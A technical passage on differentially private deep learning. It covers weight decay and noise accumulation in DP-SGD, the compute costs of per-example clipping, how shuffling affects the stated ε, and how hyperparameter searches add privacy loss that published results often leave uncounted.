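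Some private training uses a learning rate schedule. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, Anil, Ghazi and colleagues (2021) trained a language model with a private version of Adam, raising η steadily for the first 7,500 steps and then lowering it until step 20,000. They didn't compare this schedule with a constant rate. For an image classifier, a constant rate with weight averaging is simpler and leaves one fewer setting to search over.

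### Weight decay costs no privacy

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t \;-\; \eta\,\tilde g_t ,$$

where g̃ is the clipped and noisy average gradient. The shrinking uses only the current weights, which the algorithm computed from earlier noisy gradients. It is therefore post-processing, and ε stays the same. Chooi and colleagues use this argument to prove that their private AdamW has the same guarantee as DP-SGD.

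Another way to implement weight decay is to add a penalty on large weights to each image's error, so that λw becomes part of each image's gradient before clipping. This is also private, since clipping still limits every gradient to length C, but it works badly. If an image's gradient has length 8 and C is 1, clipping divides the whole gradient by 8, including the decay. The strength of the decay then depends on how many images the algorithm clips, and the penalty leaves less of the allowed length for the rest of the image's gradient.

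### What decay does to the noise

Since each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, it also shrinks the noise already in them. Write v for the variance of the accumulated noise in one weight. Each step changes it to

$$v_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\,v_t + \frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B^2}.$$

Without decay, v grows by the same amount every step. With decay, it grows until the shrinking balances the new noise, and levels off at approximately

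$$v \approx \frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2\lambda B^2}.$$

This takes a few multiples of 1/(2ηλ) steps. A run much shorter than that ends before decay has had much effect.

Weight decay reduces the noise in the weights, but it also shrinks what the network has learned. Suppose the gradient pointed in the same direction at every step. The table shows how much of the accumulated gradient would remain after decay, and how the ratio of gradient to noise would change, for η = 2, σ = 3, T = 2,500 and B = 4,096.

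| λ | Noise in each weight | Gradient kept | Gradient ÷ noise, compared with no decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.00005 | 0.065 | 88% | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | 0.033 | 37% | 82% |
| 0.005 | 0.010 | 4% | 28% |

With λ = 0.005, the noise falls to a seventh of its value without decay, but the gradient's contribution falls to a twenty-fifth. Decay always lowers the ratio of gradient to noise in this example, because it gives old steps less weight than new ones, and independent noise averages out best when all steps have equal weight. Decay therefore can't be justified as a noise filter. It may still help for other reasons, and forgetting old gradients can be useful because real gradients change direction.

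The table also suggests how weight decay could easily do harm by accident. Ordinary recipes for Wide-ResNets combine λ = 0.0005 with a learning rate of η = 0.1. Raising η to 4, as De and colleagues did, while keeping that λ makes the decay at each step 40 times as strong.

### Converting λ between papers

The quantity to compare between papers is ηλ, the fraction by which each step shrinks the weights. With plain DP-SGD, if writing the update differently changes η, λ has to change too to keep ηλ the same.

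Bu and colleagues prove an exact version of this for automatic clipping, which scales every gradient to nearly the same length R. The private gradient is then R times what it would be with R = 1, so

$$\eta\,(R\,\hat g + \lambda w) \;=\; (\eta R)\left(\hat g + \frac{\lambda}{R}\,w\right).$$

Training with scale R, learning rate η and weight decay λ is the same as training with scale 1, learning rate ηR and weight decay λ/R. For example, R = 0.1 with η = 20 and λ = 0.00005 is equivalent to R = 1 with η = 2 and λ = 0.0005. In both cases, weight decay shrinks the weights by 0.1% per step.

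With adaptive optimisers the conversion depends on where the decay enters:

| Optimiser | Learning rate at R = 1 | Weight decay at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without momentum | ηR | λ/R |
| Adam, with λw added to the gradient | η | λ/R |
| AdamW, with decay applied separately | η | λ |

With Adam, the clipping norm R cancels out of the step, so the learning rate η can stay the same when R changes. But if the weight decay term λw is added to the gradient before Adam rescales it, its strength relative to the gradient still depends on R. AdamW applies weight decay separately from this rescaling, so neither η nor λ needs to change.

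A search over the clipping norm can go wrong if the weight decay λ isn't adjusted when the learning rate η changes. Suppose someone lowers C from 1 to 0.001 in the standard update and raises η from 1 to 1,000 to compensate, but leaves λ at 0.0001. The gradient part of the step stays about the same, but the decay now removes 10% of every weight at every step.

### Layers that ignore the size of their weights

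In many modern networks, a normalisation step rescales each layer's output, which cancels the effect of doubling all the layer's weights. Doubling the weights of a convolutional layer in De and colleagues' networks also has no effect, because weight standardisation rescales the weights before the layer uses them.

The size of the weights still matters for training. If a layer's weights are twice as large, a change of a given size alters their direction only half as much, so the gradient is half as long. Anil and colleagues point out that in private training, noise makes the weights grow steadily, which shrinks the gradients and slows learning. To stop the growth, they use a much larger weight decay than in ordinary training.

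If an image's gradient is still longer than C after shrinking, clipping brings it to length C just as it would have before, so it loses nothing relative to the noise. Learning still slows down, because only the direction of the weights matters in these layers, and a step of the same length turns a long weight vector through a smaller angle than a short one.

By the equations above, once noise makes up most of a layer's weights, the noise in step t rotates the weight vector by about 1/√t radians if there is no weight decay. That is about 6° at step 100 and 1° at step 2,500, whatever the values of η and σ. With weight decay, the angle levels off at √(2ηλ) radians, or 2.6° if ηλ is 0.001. Weight decay therefore sets a lower limit on the effective learning rate in these layers.

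For WRN-16-4 with η = 4 and σ = 3, the accumulated noise becomes larger than the initial weights after about 50 to 200 steps. From then on, a constant η acts like a falling learning rate in the convolutional layers. This may be another reason why De and colleagues gained nothing from an explicit schedule or from weight decay, which would cancel the effect. They didn't test this explanation.

### Does weight decay help?

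De and colleagues say that weight decay and dropout lowered both training and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they used neither. They don't say which values of λ they tried or how much accuracy they lost. Tramèr and Boneh left out weight decay because it is usually meant to prevent overfitting, and their private models all underfitted. Their convolutional network reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without privacy but at most 59.2% at ε = 3. Leaving out weight decay was sensible, but they report no experiment that tested the choice.

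Anil and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion with BERT-Large, a language model with 340 million weights that learns by guessing missing words. They call a large weight decay crucial. They ran 30 trials that varied the learning rate, weight decay, clipping norm and two of Adam's settings, using batches of 32,768 at ε = 5.36. The best trial had a weight decay of λ = 1, the highest value allowed, and guessed 38.5% of the missing words correctly. Much larger batches later raised this to 60.5%.

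That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the search varied all five settings at once, which doesn't isolate the effect of λ, and tried no λ below 0.1, so no run had little or no decay. A λ of 1 is also less extreme than it looks, because the best learning rate was only 0.0006. Each step therefore shrank the weights by at most 0.06%, less than λ = 0.0005 would with De and colleagues' η of 4.

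*Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes private training on legal text that started from an already trained BERT. Changing the weight decay had almost no effect. The suggested reason is that a well-trained starting point makes the weights more stable.

There is little recent evidence on weight decay. Chooi and colleagues credit it with large gains for their private AdamW, but their settings make this very unlikely. On CIFAR-10 they report 59.3% accuracy at ε = 3, compared with 54.1% for private Adam. They used λ = 0.00001 and η = 0.0015 for about 3,400 steps, so decay shrank the weights by about 0.005% over the whole run, which is too little to plausibly explain a 5-point gain. That λ was also the smallest of the four values they tried, which suggests that less decay was better.

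Their results on a text task have the same problem. The gain is more than 15 points, but even the largest η and λ they searched would have shrunk the weights by less than 2%. They took the private Adam figures from an earlier paper and tuned only their own optimiser, so differences in tuning or training setup are a more likely cause of the gain than weight decay.

Differences in run length could reconcile the conflicting results. Anil and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, eight times as many as De and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. In a longer run, growing weights have more time to bring learning almost to a halt, so a minimum effective learning rate becomes more valuable. Runs that start from a trained network are usually shorter and take smaller steps, so the weights grow less and weight decay matters less.

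If so, weight decay should help most in very long private runs on images, such as De and colleagues' 71,589-step run on ImageNet. They removed it there too, but don't report a comparison. The difference between Adam and SGD, or between language models and image networks, could equally explain the disagreement. Training the same image network for 2,500 and for 50,000 steps, with several values of ηλ including zero and η retuned each time, would settle much of it.

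### Dropout and momentum

Dropout also targets overfitting, which is rarely the problem in private training, and it makes each image's gradient more variable. When fine-tuning on ImageNet, De and colleagues used dropout, weight decay and a third method for reducing overfitting to reach 88.5% accuracy without privacy, but they used none of these to reach 86.7% at ε = 8.

Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. It uses gradients that already have noise added, so it doesn't increase the privacy loss, but it accumulates the noise along with the signal. With the common setting of 0.9, each noisy gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum, so η should be about ten times smaller. Tramèr and Boneh used 0.9 throughout and De and colleagues used no momentum, but neither group compared the two settings.

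The difference matters when someone copies a learning rate from one paper to another. Tramèr and Boneh's best rates for CIFAR-10 were 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the model, for a batch size of 512 and C = 0.1. Converting them to De and colleagues' setup means multiplying by 0.1 for the clipping norm, by 10 for the momentum and by 8 for a batch size of 4,096. The results are 2 and 4, the same rates De and colleagues found at ε = 1 and ε = 8 with a quite different network.

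An image classifier trained with DP-SGD for a few thousand steps can reasonably do without weight decay, dropout and momentum, which leaves the tuning trials for η. In a much longer run, a weight decay of about 1/(ηT) is easy to try. By the calculation above, it would remove about a third of the accumulated noise and lower the ratio of gradient to noise by only 4%.

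## What does a hyperparameter search cost in compute?

A search's total compute is the compute per gradient, times the number of gradients per run, times the number of runs. Private training usually increases all three.

### Why a private gradient costs more

Ordinary training computes each layer's gradient for the whole batch with one large matrix multiplication, without computing a gradient for each image. The result holds one number per weight, whatever the batch size. Clipping needs a separate gradient for every image, and for ViT-Base, which has 86.6 million weights, each one takes about 0.35 GB of memory.

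*Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues, 2024) measured how differentially private training affects speed and memory use. On an A100, a data-centre GPU with 40 GB of memory, ordinary training of ViT-Base could process at most 268 images at once. Storing a separate gradient for each of those images would take 93 GB. Opacus, which stores these gradients, could process at most 35 images at once.

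Training can still use large batches when the limit is low. The program can split a batch of 4,096 into about 118 pieces, add up the clipped gradients from all of them, and only then add the noise and update the weights. This is called virtual batching. It leaves ε unchanged, but running many small operations is somewhat less efficient.

Most of the extra time comes from computing the separate gradients. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues timed each stage with equally large pieces in both kinds of training:

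| Stage | Ordinary training | Opacus |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass (computing the predictions) | 81 ms | 102 ms |
| Backward pass (computing the gradients) | 164 ms | 681 ms |
| Clipping and adding up | 0 ms | 27 ms |
| Updating the weights | 38 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 283 ms | 909 ms |

Training vision transformers with Opacus was 2.6 times slower than ordinary training for the smallest network and 3.2 times slower for the largest. ResNets were between 4 and 8 times slower, and making a network wider slowed it down much more than making it deeper. De and colleagues report that an NF-ResNet-50 was about 9 times slower with their own code on TPUv3 chips.

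### Clipping without storing every gradient

Clipping only needs the length of each image's gradient, and there is a way to compute the length without the gradient itself. Suppose a layer processes an image at n positions, such as the patches of a vision transformer. Write a_s for the layer's input at position s, and b_s for the gradient of the error with respect to its output there. The image's gradient for this layer is the sum of the products a_s b_sᵀ, and its squared length is

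$$\sum_{s=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (a_s\cdot a_t)\,(b_s\cdot b_t).$$

This requires n² numbers per image, regardless of the number of weights. A ViT-Base that cuts an image into 16-pixel patches has 197 positions, so n² is 38,809, compared with 2.4 million entries in each of its largest weight matrices. Once the program has computed the lengths, it multiplies each image's error by its clipping factor and runs a second backward pass, which gives the sum of the clipped gradients directly. This method is called ghost clipping.

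Ghost clipping works badly in the early layers of a convolutional network, which have many positions and few weights. In a first layer with 112 × 112 positions, it would need 157 million numbers to compute the norm of a gradient with only 9,408 entries. Mixed ghost clipping therefore uses, for each layer, whichever needs less memory: ghost clipping or computing each example's gradient in full. Long texts cause the same problem in language models, and *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) proposes a randomised method that can use less memory than either.

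In Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' tests, ghost clipping raised the number of images ViT-Base could process at once from 35 to 257, and the efficient clipping methods roughly halved the compute needed for private training. A variant called Book Keeping, which avoids the second backward pass, was slightly faster but could process only 209 images at once. The libraries they tested could not run their ResNets, because those networks use a custom layer for weight standardisation. De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 recipe also uses weight standardisation, so these savings may not be available to anyone copying it unless their library supports the layer.

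The fastest private version was written in JAX, a framework that compiles the whole computation in advance, and was only about 1.2 times slower than non-private training in PyTorch. The change of framework probably explains part of that result, since the PyTorch code was not compiled.

### Counting the gradients in a run

A run of T steps with batches of B images and K altered copies of each image computes

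$$T \times B \times K$$

gradients. The table works this out for four of De and colleagues' published settings. For comparison, an ordinary run of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 computes 10 million gradients, and one of 90 epochs on ImageNet about 114 million.

| Private run | T | B | K | Gradients | Compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-4, ε = 1 | 875 | 4,096 | 16 | 57 million | 6 times |
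| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-4, ε = 8 | 2,468 | 4,096 | 16 | 162 million | 16 times |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-40-4, ε = 8 | 2,000 | 16,384 | 32 | 1.05 billion | 105 times |
| ImageNet, NF-ResNet-50, ε = 8 | 71,589 | 16,384 | 4 | 4.69 billion | 41 times |

The second run lasts 202 epochs, almost exactly as long as the ordinary one. All of its extra computation comes from the 16 altered copies of each image, which raised accuracy by about 7 points in the tests with the 40-layer network. In the third run, the larger batch and doubling K both add computation.

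The program needs to store and clip only one gradient per image, even with 16 altered copies of each. The average of the copies' gradients is the gradient of their average error, so the program can compute it in a single backward pass. This spreads the overhead of clipping over all 16 copies. If each gradient in the second run were still four times as slow to compute as in ordinary training, the run would take 65 times as long as the ordinary one, but the true factor is probably lower.

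Private training can take a lot of compute even without altered copies of the images. De and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of an NF-ResNet-50 on Places-365, a dataset of 1.8 million scene photographs, with and without privacy. The private run took 223,939 steps with batches of 4,096, and the ordinary run took 8,250 steps with batches of 1,024. The private run therefore computed 917 million gradients, 109 times as many as the ordinary run's 8.4 million. Its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 57.0% for the ordinary run.

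Fine-tuning only the last layer takes much less compute. If the images are not altered during training, the rest of the network produces the same features for an image every time. De and colleagues computed the features for ImageNet once and stored them on disk, so they only had to train a single layer in each later trial. This made batches of 262,144 practical.

### What researchers have spent on searches

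For CIFAR-10, De and colleagues ran what they call thorough sweeps. They varied the learning rate on a logarithmic grid and the number of steps on a linear one, used the privacy accountant to find σ for each pair, and made sure the best values were not on the edge of the grid. They don't report the number of trials or the hours. Their plots show averages over five runs for batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. A grid of five learning rates by five run lengths, with five random seeds at each of seven batch sizes, would take 875 runs. They saved compute in these sweeps by leaving out data augmentation, which cut the number of gradients computed per run to a sixteenth.

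*Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* reports an ImageNet search over only a few values of the learning rate η and noise multiplier σ, with one seed. One ImageNet run computes as many gradients as 464 unaugmented CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8, and each gradient is for a larger network and a larger image. According to the paper, σ was chosen on large datasets to keep the number of steps within the computing budget. The 32.4% accuracy is therefore the best result found within that budget, and a fuller search might well have beaten it.

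Few papers give running times. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) reports them for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with one H100 GPU. Training with private Adam took 3.8 hours at 219 images a second, which works out to about 60 epochs. The paper's own method, which compresses the gradients by random projection, took 3.1 hours. A grid search set the clipping norm and learning rate for each method and dataset. At 3.8 hours per trial, a five-by-five grid for private Adam would take 95 hours on the same GPU.

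A cleverer search can need fewer trials than a grid. Priyanshu and Mireshghallah (2021), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for Differentially Private Deep Learning*, compared a grid with three adaptive methods, which use the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. Evolutionary search combines and mutates the best settings so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the result, and their reinforcement learning method trains a small network to predict it. They tuned only σ and η, on a Tesla P100, an older GPU. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

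| Search method | Hours to its best result | Accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 150.0 | 44.9% | 0.600 |
| Evolutionary | 11.1 | 38.0% | 0.599 |
| Bayesian | 49.6 | 43.9% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.0 | 44.9% | 0.590 |

Evolutionary search ran 14 times as fast as the grid, but the setting it found is 7 points less accurate at practically the same ε. The searches maximised a weighted sum of e^(−validation loss) and e^(−ε) rather than accuracy, and the evolutionary result scores higher than the grid's on that sum. For someone who has fixed ε and wants the most accurate classifier, the other two methods are more useful: reinforcement learning matched the grid's accuracy in about a third of the time, and Bayesian optimisation came within a point or so. These comparisons are weak evidence because every experiment used the same random seed. The ε in the table accounts only for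 the chosen run, not the other trials.

### Three searches worked out

The next table estimates the compute needed for three searches based on De and colleagues' settings. It assumes that one GPU processes 2,000 gradients a second for WRN-16-4 and 200 for NF-ResNet-50 on full-size images. Both speeds are round guesses, and the second was chosen to be close to the 219 measured for the vision transformer. Anyone with a measured speed can rescale the last column.

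| Search | Trials | Gradients | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small: WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, no augmentation | 5 learning rates, one seed | 51 million | 7 hours |
| Medium: WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 with K = 16, at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 5 learning rates × 5 values of σ at each ε, then 5 more runs of each winner | 12.1 billion | 70 days |
| ImageNet: NF-ResNet-50 at ε = 8 with K = 4 | 4 settings, one seed | 18.8 billion | 3 years |

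The medium search assumes that the trials at each ε take as many steps on average as the published run. It repeats only the winners, which takes 120 runs and 70 days in total. Running every trial with five seeds would take 500 runs and 292 days. Whether one seed is enough depends on how close the candidates are. De and colleagues' results for WRN-16-4 had standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so if two settings differ by half a point, the worse one can easily score higher when each is run only once.

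Even four trials on ImageNet need a cluster. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that private training on 80 GPUs reached 69% of the ideal speed-up, compared with 53% for ordinary training, because private training is slower and so puts less strain on the network connecting the machines. At that efficiency, the four trials would take about 20 days on 80 GPUs. A five-by-five grid would take more than four months, which explains why nobody tunes private ImageNet training from scratch the way they tune CIFAR-10, and why there is so much interest in trials that need less compute.

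### What shuffling does to the stated ε

Privacy guarantees are usually calculated for Poisson sampling, which draws each example independently at random. Some published running times leave out part of the compute this takes, because the code shuffles the dataset instead.

Shuffling can leak more than Poisson sampling. Suppose each gradient is a single number, the batches hold four images, and every image has a gradient of −1 except the target, which has +1. Every shuffled batch then sums to −4, except the one with the target, which sums to −2. If someone replaces the target with a blank whose gradient is zero, that batch sums to −3. An attacker can find the batch with the highest noisy sum and check whether it is closer to −2 or −3. The other images help locate the target because every batch has exactly four places. They don't help under Poisson sampling, where their positions don't depend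 on the target's.

*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset like this to prove lower bounds on the true ε over many epochs. The result depends heavily on whether the program reshuffles the data each epoch. For example, De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run used σ = 3 and 2,468 steps, with a stated ε of 8. If the order stayed the same in every epoch, the formulas in *Scalable DP-SGD* would give an ε of about 31, the same as with no random sampling.

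With a fresh shuffle for each epoch, the true value is probably much closer to 8, because the noise hides which batch the target is in and the attacker has to find it again in every epoch. But nobody has a tight upper bound, and the known bounds are often no better than assuming no shuffling. The gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling is widest when σ is small. At very large ε it reverses, and shuffling needs slightly less noise.

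Attacks on real training runs support this. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on pictures of clothing, using shuffled batches and a claimed ε of 1. Their attack showed that the true ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100. With batches of 1,000, the lower bound was 0.96, which is consistent with the claim. The largest gaps they found were about fourfold and required a very strong attacker who can insert chosen gradients into the training run.

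Less thorough shuffling leaks more information. Annamalai and colleagues tested a version that forms the batches first and then shuffles only the order of the batches. When the claimed ε was 0.1, the true value was at least 1.00. They found this or a similar variation in 2.6% of the public code repositories they checked, all for ordinary training, where it does no harm to privacy. Someone who adds DP-SGD to such code would get weaker privacy than claimed without noticing.

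A stated ε is probably close to correct for large batches and σ of 3 or more if the code reshuffles every epoch. With batches of a few hundred and σ below 1, it could be wrong by a factor of several, and such settings would look better in a search than they are.

### What correct sampling costs

Poisson sampling produces batches that vary in size, with a standard deviation of about 61 images when the average batch is 4,096 out of 50,000. Frameworks that compile code for a fixed batch size may have to recompile whenever the size changes, which can take more time than the compiled code saves.

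The usual remedy is to fix a maximum batch size, fill smaller batches with dummy images of weight zero, and drop images at random from larger ones. Dropping images changes the sampling slightly, so Chua and colleagues add a correction to δ and suggest a maximum that makes this correction negligible. By their rule, a maximum of about 4,630 would be enough for the CIFAR-10 run at ε = 8. Padding every batch to that size adds 13% to the computation. Virtual batching wastes less computation because only the last piece of each batch needs padding. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues' JAX version works this way, so the factor of 1.2 already accounts for correct sampling.

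Reading the data can be a bigger problem than computing the gradients. Poisson sampling needs access to any image at any time, which is fast if the dataset fits in memory, as CIFAR-10 does, but slow if the images have to be read from disk. For very large datasets, *Scalable DP-SGD* describes assigning examples to batches in advance on many machines in parallel.

Balls-and-bins sampling is closer to what existing code does. In *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (2024), Chua, Ghazi and colleagues put each image into one random batch per epoch, as shuffling does, but choose the batch independently of the other images. Batches therefore vary in size, and the other images no longer reveal which batch contains the target. They show that the guarantee is always better than for shuffling and, at practical settings, similar to Poisson sampling or better. Computing ε requires simulation rather than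 a formula. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) describes a version with padded and truncated batches that needs no more gradient computations than shuffling. A related scheme assigns each image to a fixed number of random batches across the run, and *Better Batches, Better Privacy* (2026) gives experimental evidence that it improves on Poisson sampling for DP-SGD.

Switching to correct sampling seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. *Scalable DP-SGD* reports that shuffling and Poisson sampling performed about equally well at the same σ on 46 million ad-click records. If that holds for images, settings found with shuffled batches are a good starting point for a correctly sampled run, and only the final model has to be retrained. Annamalai and colleagues warn that the best settings may differ between the two methods, so it is worth trying a few learning rates around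 the old one.

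## Does the search itself leak private data, and do researchers count it?

Every trial in a search on private images uses those images, so they affect which settings are chosen. The ε of the final run doesn't account for that influence.

### How a chosen setting can reveal who was in the data

*Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) gives a small example of how the chosen hyperparameter can leak private data. Papernot and Steinke trained a support vector machine, here a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line, on 40 points in a plane. Its one hyperparameter, α, sets how heavily training penalises points on the wrong side of the line. Raising α lowered the accuracy on these 40 points. After they added eight outliers, labelled as one class but lying close to the other, accuracy was best at around α = 8. An attacker who knows the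 other points and learns that the search chose α = 8 can infer that the outliers were in the training set.

This example is constructed, since its trials had no privacy protection and it took eight identical outliers to change the best setting. It is still evidence against the common shortcut of tuning without noise and then running DP-SGD once with the winning settings. The noise-free search for C that Kurakin and colleagues proposed has the same problem if it uses the private images.

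Making every trial private limits the leak but doesn't remove it. Suppose a training run diverges half the time if a certain scan is in the training set, and 18.4% of the time if it isn't. The two probabilities differ by a factor of e, and the probabilities of not diverging differ by less, so a single trial satisfies ε = 1. If the search runs ten trials and releases the best model, it releases a diverged model only when all ten diverge. That happens about once in 1,000 searches with the scan and once in 23 million without it. The ratio is e¹⁰, so the whole search has ε = 10, the sum over its trials. Allowing a δ of 10⁻⁵ barely lowers this ε, because the one-in-1,000 probability is far larger than δ.

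Following an observation by Liu and Talwar, Papernot and Steinke show that for a fixed number of trials, no privacy bound that holds for every private algorithm can be lower than the sum of the trials' ε's, even if only the best result is released. The chosen setting can leak information in the same way. If the scan makes training diverge more often at high learning rates, a search over η will pick a low rate more often when the scan is present.

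### Validation images, early stopping and the length of the run

Selecting a configuration requires scoring the trials. Papernot and Steinke point out that scoring them on the training images uses those images again and needs its own share of the privacy budget. Scoring on held-out images avoids this, but if those images are also private, the patients in them need protection too. DP-SGD doesn't protect them because it clips and adds noise only to gradients from the training images. *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) is motivated by the risk that the selected configuration can leak information about sensitive validation data.

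One validation image changes the number of correct answers by at most 1, so a little noise is enough to close this leak. With 5,000 validation images and 20 trials, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each trial's count gives each validation patient a guarantee of about ε = 0.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The noise in each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points. Many experiments avoid the issue through their assumptions about which data is private. Wei and colleagues, for example, treat the training set as private and the test set as public.

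Early stopping is safe unless the decision uses private images without protection, for example by checking the exact loss on them. As De and colleagues note, the accounting for DP-SGD covers every intermediate model as well as the last one, so a researcher can keep the model from step 1,200 of a planned 2,500 without exceeding the budget. They should still report the ε for all 2,500 steps, because they used the results to decide where to stop.

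Choosing between two planned training lengths takes two trials that both use the private images, because a longer run needs a larger σ from its first step.

### What it costs to count every trial

The simplest way to account for the search's privacy loss is to compose all the trials, as if they were one long training run. The arithmetic is easiest with a different privacy parameter, μ. An algorithm has parameter μ if determining from its output whether one image was in the data is at least as hard as determining whether a single draw came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by μ. This comparison approximately describes the privacy of a DP-SGD run with many steps.

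An attacker who sees k equal trials has k such draws. Averaging them leaves the shift at μ but divides the noise by √k, so the combined parameter is

$$\mu_{\text{search}} = \mu\sqrt{k}.$$

Twenty identical trials therefore have a combined μ about 4.5 times that of one trial. If the trials differ, the squares of their μ values add, so a trial with half the μ of a full run contributes a quarter as much to the sum.

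A single run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ ≈ 1.66. The table converts the total μ back to ε, and also shows the ε allowed for each run when the total ε is fixed at 8.

| Trials | Total ε if each trial has ε = 8 | ε per trial if the total must be 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 59 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 209 | 0.6 |

The total ε grows faster than √k because it includes a μ² term that dominates when μ is large. At ε = 59, the privacy guarantee is practically meaningless.

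The last column shows how much lower accuracy would be if the privacy budget included the search. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, 65.9% at ε = 2 and 56.8% at ε = 1. If 20 trials compose to a total of ε = 8, each has ε = 1.4, and the best model would probably be about 60% accurate. A single run at ε = 8 with well-guessed settings would be about 20 points more accurate.

Composition has two advantages over tighter accounting methods. It covers the release of every trial's results, such as a plot of accuracy against learning rate, and not just the best trial. It also stays valid when each trial depends on the results of earlier ones, as in Bayesian optimisation. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, the tighter bounds for random search don't hold in that case.

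### What papers report

Most papers count only the privacy loss from the final training run. Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*, say that work with state-of-the-art results usually ignores the privacy loss from tuning on the training set. They cite six examples, including papers by De and colleagues and by Kurakin and colleagues. Bao and Bindschaedler write that researchers should ideally account for this loss.

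De and colleagues at least say so openly, and explain that they preferred thorough sweeps on the same dataset in order to understand how DP-SGD's hyperparameters affect its performance. This is a fair defence for research on benchmarks. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are public, so the search exposed nothing secret. A badly tuned baseline would also be weak evidence of what DP-SGD can do.

The objection is that someone starting with only private data could not achieve both the reported accuracy and the reported ε. For example, a hospital with only its own scans could run 20 trials on them to choose its settings, but its true privacy guarantee would then be far weaker than the published one. It could instead copy published settings and train once, so that only one run adds to the privacy loss, but those settings may not suit its scans.

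Leaving tuning out of the privacy budget can also change which method looks best. Wei and colleagues are unusual in reporting results with and without tuning counted. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a private version of Adam at its default learning rate, and tuned only the settings that control clipping. The table shows test accuracy at ε = 2. "Counted" means all the trials together had to fit within the budget.

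| Method | Trials | Tuning not counted | Tuning counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD with fixed C | 10 | 48.3% | 38.8% |
| Quantile tracking (Andrew and colleagues) | 45 | 49.2% | 31.5% |
| Scheduled C (Du and colleagues) | 90 | 49.5% | 28.4% |
| DC-SGD, error-minimising version | 1 | 48.9% | 48.6% |

When the search is counted, Du and colleagues' method drops from first place to last. DC-SGD, Wei and colleagues' own method, beats plain DP-SGD by about half a point in one column and by 10 points in the other. The comparison somewhat favours DC-SGD, because it runs at defaults chosen by people who had experimented with similar benchmarks. All the accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, where De and colleagues got 65.9% at the same ε. But the effect of counting the search is much too large for either problem to explain. The effect is smaller at ε = 8, where plain DP-SGD drops from 53.8% to 49.3%.

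Wei and colleagues also tried accounting for the search with Liu and Talwar's private selection method, whose privacy loss hardly depends on the number of trials. With only ten trials, it did worse than composition, at 30.4% for plain DP-SGD at ε = 2.

Another approach is to remove the need for tuning, so that a single training run is enough. *Towards hyperparameter-free optimization with differential privacy* (2025) argues for a privacy guarantee that covers tuning as well as training, and tries to get one this way.

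### What authors should state

Ponomareva and colleagues argue that ε and δ alone are not enough, and ask authors to report:

- who has to be trusted, for example a central service that holds the raw data
- which uses of the private data the guarantee covers, and in particular whether it covers tuning or only one training run
- what the algorithm is assumed to release, such as the last model or all the intermediate ones
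- what counts as one record, and whether the labels have protection too
- which definition of neighbouring datasets they used
- which accountant they used, and whether its assumptions, such as independent sampling, hold in the actual code
- the formal guarantee for the final model and for the tuning process
- the code, where possible.

Researchers who tune on private data should at least report a guarantee for the final training run and state clearly that it covers only that run. Ideally, they would also report a second, weaker guarantee that includes the search. For example, someone who ran 20 trials at ε = 8 and released the best would report ε = 8 for the final run and ε = 59 with the search included.

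Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer who has worked with a dataset for years may suggest a learning rate that is "probably pretty good", and that nobody can calculate how much private information went into that guess. They also call attacks through hyperparameters theoretical and say that training the final model with differential privacy matters most.

### How much does tuning leak in practice?

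The composed bound assumes the worst case, and so does the tighter one for private selection. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, measured how much an attacker can actually learn from a search. They repeated the following game 2,000 times for each experiment:

1. Flip a coin to decide whether the training set includes one extra example.
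2. Run a whole search with DP-SGD, varying the clipping norm, the learning rate and the number of steps. Every trial has the same ε. The number of trials is random and averages 21, as the proven bound requires.
3. Show the attacker the winning run, including the weights and the noisy gradient at every step.
4. Let the attacker guess the result of the coin flip.

The attacker guesses whether the extra example was used in training by checking how closely the noisy gradients line up with that example's gradient. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε of the search. The stronger version of the attack uses an artificial example whose gradient has length C and changes only one weight, which makes the example much easier to detect than a real picture.

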